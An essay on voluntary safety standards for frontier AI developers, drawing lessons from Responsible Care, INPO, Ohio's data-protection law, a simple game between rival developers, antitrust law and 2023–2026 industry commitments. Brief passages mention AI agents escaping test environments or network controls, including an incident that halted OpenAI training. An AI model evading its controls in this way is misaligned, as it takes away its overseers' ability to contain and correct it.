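King and Lenox also point out that a company could use membership as insurance. After an accident, it could argue that it had followed accepted practice and was therefore not negligent. Supporters of an AI standard promise this legal benefit to careful developers, but in a programme without checks, careless companies can claim it too. Careless companies may have more reason to join, since they are more likely to need a defence.

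### Companies that choose to join

Comparisons like this are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to reduce joined to get help, their slow progress would not show that the programme had failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at pressure on a company's other plants. For example, if local regulation forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant may also become a member even though it faces no such pressure. Economists can use this kind of membership to estimate the programme's effect, provided that cleaner methods do not spread between a company's plants.

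The working paper version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than similar non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members', more than a typical year's improvement for plants in the sample. The published version (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used 3,278 plants and estimated that members' toxicity-weighted pollution increased by about 16% on average. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version provides evidence that the programme reduced pollution.

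The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. This may be because an explosion can kill the company's own workers and stop production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has its own reasons to adopt a good safety practice once it learns of it.

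If that explanation is correct, AI developers will follow shared advice most readily where they bear the losses themselves. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, so it may welcome a common standard for security. It has less reason of its own to prevent customers from misusing the model against strangers, so rules on misuse would probably need stronger enforcement.

### Adding outside certification

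Outside audits were the obvious remedy for weak checking. The trade association replaced its codes with a new management system. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had also introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to get outside certification.

Certification does not seem to have helped much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Accidents are rare, so the second study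 could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions result is stronger evidence that certification had little effect.

One likely reason is that the auditors examined management systems. A company can have an excellent procedure for setting targets and still set easy ones. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly confirm that the company tests every model, keeps records and trains its staff, without noticing that the tests are too easy to reveal a dangerous capability.

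The industry's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits. It gives no comparison with non-members, which matters because the experience of the 1990s shows that members' emissions could fall without the programme contributing.

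Responsible Care may have done more for the chemical industry's reputation than for the environment. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the programme began. Companies may therefore have got much of what they wanted from the programme without reducing their emissions any faster. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them without fixing the underlying problem.

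### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

American nuclear utilities accepted much more intrusive checks. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a panel set up by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members help write its performance objectives and provide engineers for the teams that inspect one another's plants. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's commitment to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others, an interdependence reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

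INPO can put pressure on a poor performer through confidential reports, appeals to the company's board and changes of senior executives, according to slides from a talk at CSIS, a research institute in Washington. A plant's rating also affects its insurance, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which the industry gave it more authority. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives similar reasons for its success in slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, and adds the personal involvement of chief executives.

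The NRC backs up INPO's oversight and has a statutory duty to check that each operator meets federal safety rules. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the best-known dispute, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the utility's top executives left only after INPO took its complaints to the board in 1988.

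According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also noted that it had some advantages over Responsible Care: it covered fewer companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that closed a reactor for repairs in the 1980s was unlikely to lose its customers to a rival, but an AI developer that delays a model might lose customers this way.

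INPO's own contribution to safety is difficult to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Safety may also have improved because the NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island and because operators gained experience with their reactors. If all the large AI developers signed a standard in the same month, researchers would have the same difficulty measuring its effect.

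INPO's confidentiality also limits its lessons for negligence law. Operators can admit mistakes more freely when their reports stay private, but those reports then do little to help the public or a jury understand what reasonable care requires. An AI body modeled on INPO might make developers more careful without making their legal duties much clearer.

William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said the commission might recommend a body like INPO for the oil industry. He wanted it to supplement strong federal regulation. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

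### Ohio's reward for good cybersecurity

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, instead gives companies a legal defence if they are sued after a data breach, provided they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. IAPP's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act* explains that the law sets no minimum level of security and does not punish companies that ignore it. Some companies can also qualify by complying with sector rules, which include federal laws on health and financial data and the payment card industry's own standard, according to the Goering Center's *Ohio’s new data protection act* (2019).

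The company must, among other things, have a written programme that protects personal information against foreseeable threats, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* stresses that, to use the defence, the company has to prove that its programme meets all the requirements. That could still mean a long dispute between experts over whether the company's controls matched the framework or existed only on paper.

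The law also has a narrow scope. Perlov (2019), in *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*, describes it as a defence to tort actions brought in Ohio alleging that poor security caused a breach. Customers may have other claims, such as breach of contract, or be able to sue in another state. The law therefore gives a company with customers across the country much less certainty than one that does all its business in Ohio.

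Other states soon copied the idea. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls Ohio's law a model for later ones but notes that these laws vary by state and are still at an early stage. Connecticut's, for instance, protects complying companies only from punitive damages, so they may still have to compensate victims.

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that Ohio's law improved security or changed the outcome of lawsuits. Ohio State University's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a discussion of the law, asked whether the defence would convince companies to improve their programmes and how it would affect litigation, and both questions still seem to be open. Other states copied the law, which shows that legislators liked it but is weak evidence that it works.

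A good study would have to separate the security work that the law prompted from work companies were already doing. Suppose 100 companies claim the defence, and 90 of them already followed a recognised framework. The law would have improved at most ten security programmes while giving all 100 companies some protection from lawsuits. A researcher would also need reliable data on breaches, including those that companies never noticed, because counting only reported breaches might make a company look less secure when it gets better at detecting them.

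Ohio found a practical way to deal with changing technology. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies must adopt the new version within a year to keep the defence. A year may be reasonable for office networks but is probably too long for frontier models, whose tests go out of date faster.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest that a written standard is more likely to work when people can measure outcomes, the technology changes slowly, members that fall short face sanctions, and a shared reputation gives each member a stake in the others' conduct. These conditions are informed guesses because there are so few cases. The ratings in the table are also judgements.

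| Case | Measurable outcomes | Stable technology | Sanctions | Shared reputation | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standards for doctors | Yes | Partly | Malpractice suits | Weak | Practice converged; no change in health |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Yes, but accidents are rare | Mostly | Mandatory at Harvard | Partly, through a common insurer | Probably safer; size and cause disputed |
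| Responsible Care before certification | Yes | Mostly | Almost none | Strong | No extra cut in pollution; fewer accidents in one study |
| Responsible Care after certification | Yes | Mostly | Outside audits | Strong | No measurable further effect |
| INPO | Partly, through inspections and near misses | Yes | Strong, with a regulator behind them | Very strong | Rees judged it a success; no comparison group |
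| Ohio's safe harbour | Poorly | No | Only the loss of a legal defence | Weak | Unknown |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | Weak | Partly | |

AI development partly meets the condition of measurable outcomes. A developer can count how often attackers defeat its filter, or time how long its staff take to stop an agent that has escaped its controls. But it can't measure how well it prevents catastrophes by counting them. Harvard's result was doubtful even with a million operations to examine, and the leading AI developers together release perhaps a few dozen important models a year. A standard would have to rely instead on near misses and the results of deliberate attacks, which are useful only if developers report them honestly.

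AI developers change their models and methods several times a year. By contrast, a nuclear plant may run for decades on much the same design, and a patient's need for oxygen did not change while anaesthetists were negotiating their rules. Procedural rules for AI could still last. Harvard's anaesthesia rules required a qualified person to stay in the room, which remained sensible however much the equipment changed.

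Sanctions on frontier AI developers are weak. Most developers judge their own compliance with their safety frameworks, and no industry body can stop a release or remove an executive. Courts and state attorneys general can act, but often only after something has gone wrong. The chemical industry's experience with its Responsible Care program suggests that outside audits alone would not make up for weak sanctions, at least if the audits covered only management procedures.

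The last condition, a shared reputation, partly applies to AI. A disaster caused by one developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as nuclear utilities feared after Three Mile Island. But the public had trouble telling chemical companies apart, whereas many people know the leading chatbots by name. California's attorney general also sued only OpenAI over the July break-in. A careful developer might even hope to win customers from a rival that has an accident. A strong shared reputation didn't make members of Responsible Care cut pollution faster than other companies, so a partial one is unlikely to make up for weak sanctions among AI developers.

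## Whether rival developers have reason to agree

AI developers have had no disaster like Bhopal or Three Mile Island to push them towards common rules. Each developer may want its rivals to follow a strict standard while it stays free to release its own models early.

Pressure from customers, courts and regulators usually gives companies reason to make safe products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that each of these pressures may be too weak in AI.

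Customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot choose to pay more for a safer one. Developers may not know either, and an overconfident company will test too little even if it would have to pay for all the harm it caused. Much of the harm falls on people who never used the model. Some of it is so diffuse that nobody can hold a single company responsible, and a catastrophe could cost more than a developer and its insurer can pay. Regulators who cannot measure the risk may demand too much or too little, and developers can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, customers and courts would react too late.

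Hardly any regulation dealt specifically with AI in 2019. Regulation has grown since then, and developers now face lawsuits, but it is still hard to measure a model's dangers and to prove what caused an injury.

Competition makes these weaknesses worse. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, a developer may gain more by spending money on speed than on tests. When one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in about the same position as before, but with more dangerous models. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also race each other to market. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't keep cutting safety to get ahead is that regulation, liability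 and market pressure have together set a minimum that the public accepts.

The argument depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Their analysis covers only cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Senior staff at several AI companies seem to think AI development is such a case. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

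### A game between two developers

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when an agreement would help. Two developers each choose between a careful release and a quick one. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are quick. If only one is quick, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. The table gives one developer's payoff under three legal rules, and the other developer faces the same choice.

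| Developer's choice and rival's choice | No liability | Liability of 2 for any quick developer | Liability of 2, but none if both are quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quick, rival careful | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Careful, rival quick | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick, rival quick | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without liability, each developer does better by being quick, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival is quick. Both are therefore quick and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful would not help if they played only once, because each would gain by breaking it.

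Suppose that any quick developer expects to pay 2 in damages. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Both developers are careful without any agreement. Any expected liability above 1 would be enough. A shared standard would still help the developers by defining "careful", but they would not need it to trust each other.

The third rule is closer to how courts can treat custom. If both developers are quick, quick release becomes the custom and neither pays. A developer that is quick alone still pays, because its rival has shown that more care was feasible. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does. If both are careful, switching to a quick release would reduce a developer's payoff from 3 to 2. If both are quick, switching to a careful release would reduce it from 2 to 1. Both outcomes are stable, so the developers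 could stay stuck in the worse one, where both are quick.

The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. A careful release is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and a quick release is worth 2, so being careful is the better choice if *p* is above one half. An agreement can therefore work without penalties of its own if it makes each developer think the other is more likely than not to be careful. Without any liability, a quick release would be worth 1 more than a careful one at every value of *p*, so trust alone could not make being careful the better choice in a single round.

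A court can remove the bad outcome by rejecting a lax custom, as the appeal court in *The T.J. Hooper* said courts may. Let *r* be the probability that it does so when both developers have been quick. Each developer then expects 2 − 2*r* from releasing quickly when its rival does too, compared with 1 from being the only careful one. If *r* is above one half, mutual carelessness is no longer stable and only the good outcome remains. A smaller *r* also helps. If *r* is one quarter, a developer has reason to be careful once it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above one in three, rather than one in two. If courts deferred to the industry's custom, as Choi suggests, *r* would fall towards zero.

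### What the game leaves out

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate, which fit the first column of the table: trusting each other more (a higher *p*), gaining more from mutual care (the 3), losing less by being careful when a rival is quick (the 1), gaining less by being quick when a rival is careful (the 4), and suffering more when everyone is quick (the 2). A close race makes cooperation harder, since even a small saving in time might put a developer ahead.

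They suggest four ways to improve the odds. Companies and others can correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to outside scrutiny, and penalise careless companies or reward careful ones, for example with early access to new computing hardware. Scrutiny seems particularly important for a standard on release, because a developer cannot rely on its rivals' promises if it cannot check their tests.

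The game may be too pessimistic in one respect. Developers release many models, so a company that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rivals to stop cooperating next year. Askell and colleagues point out that such repeated interaction makes cooperation easier. But this works only if rivals notice the breach. Real developers can also be careful to different degrees, and they may disagree about whether a shortened test broke the agreement. A rule requiring thirty days of outside testing gives them something definite to check.

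A more serious problem is the assumption, built into the payoffs, that developers do better when all of them are careful. Suppose that mutual care is worth only 1.5 to each, because the delay is expensive and most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers. Under the third rule, both developers would then prefer the lax custom, and they might write it into their standard. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would like risks to be closer to the level best for society. If that belief is wrong, an agreement between developers could make the public less safe.

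Developers also differ in how much they can lose. A company with few assets might expect to pay only 0.5 in damages for being quick. A quick release would then be worth 3.5 to it against a careful rival, so it would choose that. Its richer rival would get 1 by staying careful, or 2 by being quick too if the courts accepted the new custom. A developer that cannot pay damages could therefore make a richer one less careful. The danger is smaller with six developers than with two, because one careless company among six does not establish a custom.

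### Reasons to sign and reasons to hold out

A developer that already does most of what a standard requires has the clearest reason to sign. It gets better evidence for its defence at little extra cost. The standard also makes its less careful rivals easier to sue, even if they refuse to join.

A common rulebook also saves money for a company that has to follow rules in several states and the EU. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as welcoming "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements". The savings are a reason to want one set of rules, but not necessarily strict ones.

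Developers also have a shared reputation to protect. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, add that sharing incidents and agreeing on safety benchmarks can benefit every participating company. A developer that learns how a rival's model escaped from a test environment can fix the same weakness in its own environment before its model exploits it.

Companies seem to cooperate most easily against a common threat. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from copying their models. Agreeing to test each other's models before release is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 covered only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared regulators. They may also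 have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret from each other.

The obvious reason for a developer to reject a shared standard is that it would delay releases. A developer that has fallen behind may think it will lose the customers it needs to catch up if it waits thirty days for outside testing. Expensive precautions such as monitoring are also harder for a company that is short of chips than for one with rich investors.

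Developers that publish their weights have a different objection. They cannot monitor users' accounts, so a standard built around monitoring would make publishing weights at all look careless. Even a rule that required every model to be tested without its safeguards would burden them most, because a hosted service could add a filter and still release a model that failed the test.

Damages awarded by American courts are also a weak threat to a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, so American companies may fear that they will slow down while it does not. A foreign company that wants American or European customers has more reason to comply, but one that only wants people to download its weights may have very little. Some of the developers that others most want to restrain are therefore among the most likely to refuse. A weaker standard would attract more of them but restrain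 them less.

### The charge that a standard protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the largest companies want safety rules in order to keep out smaller ones. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model reaches the market. The suspicion has some basis in history. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) refers to a long record of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition.

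A standard can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose that outside testing costs $5 million for each release. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can easily afford this, but a start-up that has raised $50 million will spend a tenth of its money on testing one release. The start-up also has no safety department to fill in the forms, and it may have had no say when the large companies chose the tests.

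Supporters can reply that the duties should depend on what a model can do, not on who made it. Most start-ups would then avoid the expensive tests, because their models would fall well below the thresholds. A start-up whose model could shut down a hospital would have to pay for the tests. This seems right, since the patients are in the same danger whatever the company's size, and negligence law does not excuse small companies from taking reasonable care. A published standard could also help newcomers, who would otherwise have to pay lawyers to guess what care requires.

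The standard would be voluntary, so a newcomer could use cheaper precautions and try to prove in court that they worked as well. But it would start at a disadvantage, because it would be arguing against experts from the companies that wrote the standard.

Each rule therefore needs its own justification. A requirement to monitor accounts suits companies with hosted services and shuts out those that publish weights. The requirement is fair if a model is dangerous without monitoring, but it only protects hosted services from competition if outside testers find that even the version without safeguards cannot do serious harm. It would help if independent testers decided which models pass, the reasons for each threshold were published, and smaller developers and people outside the industry took part in the drafting.

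Incumbents could also misuse a standard by making it too lax. A company that mainly wants a legal defence would favour rules it already meets, whereas one that wants to exclude rivals would favour expensive rules. Critics who look only for barriers to entry could miss a standard that is cheap for all developers to meet but protects only them.

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned a request for protection from antitrust law, not the idea of a standard. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether such protection would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

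### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead lists several ways developers might cooperate on safety, including joint testing, shared incident reports and computing resources, technical standards, and pauses in development. A pause raises the hardest questions, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

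Competitors can generally exchange technical information about threats. In an April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of items such as attack signatures and defensive measures was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information differs from prices, output, costs and business plans, which competitors could use to stop competing. A legal analysis on Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI. Sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques resembles the cybersecurity case, while discussing release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation comes closer to restricting competition.

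A shared standard could contain both kinds of cooperation. Consider three possible clauses:

- Every developer gives outside testers thirty days with a new model before releasing it.
- Developers tell each other when they plan to start testing and when they hope to launch.
- No developer releases a model above a certain threshold until all the others agree that it is safe.

The first clause affects timing, but each company still chooses when to train, test and launch its models, and can start testing earlier to launch earlier. This clause should be the easiest to defend as a safety rule, but it still carries some risk because the Mondaq analysis lists technical standards and deployment conditions as sensitive subjects. The second clause reveals business plans that an independent tester could keep confidential. The third gives rivals a veto over a competitor's product and would be very hard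 to defend.

An agreement that restricts competition may be unlawful even if its purpose is safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Developers would therefore do better to show that their standard helps competition, for example by giving customers reliable information about which models have passed the same tests.

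OpenAI's charter shows how one company's promise can turn into an agreement with a rival. The company says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to building highly capable general AI first. Felstead explains that a company can stop competing without an agreement, but would need the other project's consent to assist it. If the two worked out terms, a court might treat those terms as an illegal restriction on output.

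### The dispute over a slowdown in 2026

A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 concerns the difference between separate and joint restraint. Four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow development, reducing the value of paid subscriptions. The complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated pacing and leaders of the other companies publicly supported him. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to each company deciding for itself to slow down. Their claims remain allegations, and they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressed similar opinions.

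Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work could start without an exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also thought no exemption was needed for the talks that the three companies had been holding for several weeks. Those talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown, so Lehane's view does not show that a joint slowdown would be lawful. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies made a much broader request, asking Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

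According to the Mondaq analysis, current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption, though for different reasons. On 14 September Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or untested products and that AI companies were not exempt from them. The next day her successor, Andrew Ferguson, was reported as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in a podcast of 19 September that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that genuine cooperation on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

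Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement to explain his openness to such work. The press reported in September that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. These statements are encouraging for a standard on testing and incident reports, but much less so for companies that want to agree on a pace of development.

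Favourable statements from officials cannot remove all the antitrust risk. Agency guidance may persuade a court, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. There is also no general guidance in place, because the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones only in early 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the revision in July. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question about AI opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law.

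Two existing statutes partly protect cooperating developers from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that are clearly linked to a safety risk, limited in time and open to review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but it was not written for AI safety in general. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Their proposal would protect incident sharing better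 than it would protect the other parts of a release standard.

European law raises similar questions. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm. It can apply to an American developer with customers in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation and concluded that careful drafting should keep them from raising serious concerns. A developer would still need legal advice in both the US and Europe before signing.

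In the United States, developers can reduce antitrust uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan. The department would need to see the clauses, so the companies would have to draft much of the standard before learning whether it objected. Their first request could cover outside testing and incident reports, with any agreement on pace left for a separate request.

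## What voluntary agreements have achieved so far

AI companies began making joint promises about safety in 2023, before any American law required them to publish a safety framework. Their record suggests that norms can emerge without regulation, but mainly when they require little sacrifice or when outsiders can easily see that companies are following them. Most leading developers now publish frameworks and let outsiders test some of their models. They have been much less willing to promise to hold a model back while a rival releases one, and no agreement so far carries a known penalty for breaking it.

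### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best available at the time. The commitments did not specify how long the testing should take, and nobody was responsible for checking the testing.

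In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This helps engineers fix weaknesses that a rival has already found. But the Forum does not approve releases or punish members, and a jury cannot learn what members consider reasonable from information they share in confidence.

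The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. Each company also promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

Frameworks had begun to spread before the Seoul meeting, though no law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the companies met. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, including some that had shown little sign of writing one before they signed the Seoul commitments. One was G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, which presented its framework as part of its commitment to the Seoul promises, according to Fast Company Middle East's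 *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance*. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six months to publish it.

### How well companies kept their promises

Just before that summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its own compliance. It cited an internal group that assesses risks and safeguards, and a board committee that can delay a release. Such reports are useful, but a company assessing itself can choose which promises to discuss.

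Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to score all sixteen signatories in the same way, applying a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments to each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

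The security score may partly reflect secrecy. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that hardly guards them. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit could tell the two apart by demanding internal documents. Researchers also cannot tell from the scores whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because nearly all the large American developers signed, leaving no similar non-signatories to compare them with.

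Some disputes about compliance are about what the promise meant. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report only some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the March version "experimental" and said it was keeping its promises. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so a shared standard would have to define release by who can use the model, whatever the company calls it.

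*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate or to state which capabilities would make them pause development. This method measures what companies write, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

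Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice already present in any of the twelve frameworks. After *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff can argue that a developer should have taken a precaution that some of its rivals already took. The gap between a company's own score and 52% roughly measures how many of these arguments a plaintiff could make against it. To argue for precautions that would raise the score above 52%, the plaintiff would have to persuade the jury that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them.

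For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest grade, a C+. The experts also judged the companies' plans for much more powerful systems, so the grades are a less direct measure of whether companies kept their promises.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies have retreated most clearly from promises to pause development. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

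OpenAI had allowed itself a similar retreat in April 2025 if rivals released high-risk systems "without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce any adjustment to its requirements, and would not make one that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has also warned that its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

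The companies' argument is reasonable for some dangers. If criminals can already get an equally capable hacking model with no filter, one developer's delay will not prevent many attacks. The argument is much weaker for harms that come from a developer's own product. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is just as dangerous to that user if a rival's chatbot does the same, and a rival's haste doesn't justify running tests in an insecure environment.

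These clauses also let each company decide when a rival has been careless. Suppose developer A wrongly concludes that B's new model has inadequate safeguards, and relaxes its own. B can then cite A's release to justify relaxing its safeguards too. Both have followed their published policies but are now less careful than they meant to be. Developers could end up in the worse of the two stable outcomes in the two-developer game this way. An independent body that judged whether safeguards were comparable would make such mistakes less likely.

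### Delays in 2026

Despite these weaker promises, companies held back some models in 2026. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an agent got past its network controls. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead.

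On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work.

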